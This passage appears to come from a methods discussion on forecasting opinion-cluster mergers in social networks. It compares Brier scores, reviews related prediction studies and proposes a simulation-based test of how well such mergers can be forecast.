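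The Brier score allows a fair comparison. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a merger, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. Giving every cluster a 2% chance of merging scores 0.0196, while giving the flagged clusters 24% and the rest 0.4% scores 0.0161. That is a useful improvement, but ten mergers are too few to rule out luck. At the same rate, researchers would need about 2,500 four-week observations to see 50 mergers.

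Some studies have done parts of this. The Congress model made predictions about real voting records. *Early Warning Analysis for Social Diffusion Events* (2012) used blog posts and other social media discussions to classify, as early as possible, whether the reaction to an event would become alarming, for example by leading to protests. Classifying a reaction that has already begun is easier than predicting an event before anything has happened, and it may be more realistic for mergers too, since the first bridge agents arrive by chance. But neither study concerns small opinion groups joining larger ones. The gelation studies fitted growth that had already occurred. None of these studies issued dated forecasts of an opinion merger and checked them against the outcome.

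The first stage of the test needs no platform data. Researchers could run the simulation by Hernandez and colleagues thousands of times, stop each run at a random moment, and have a forecaster who knows the true settings predict whether the minor cluster will merge soon. The forecaster's accuracy would set an upper limit on how well anyone could forecast such mergers on a real platform that followed the same rules.
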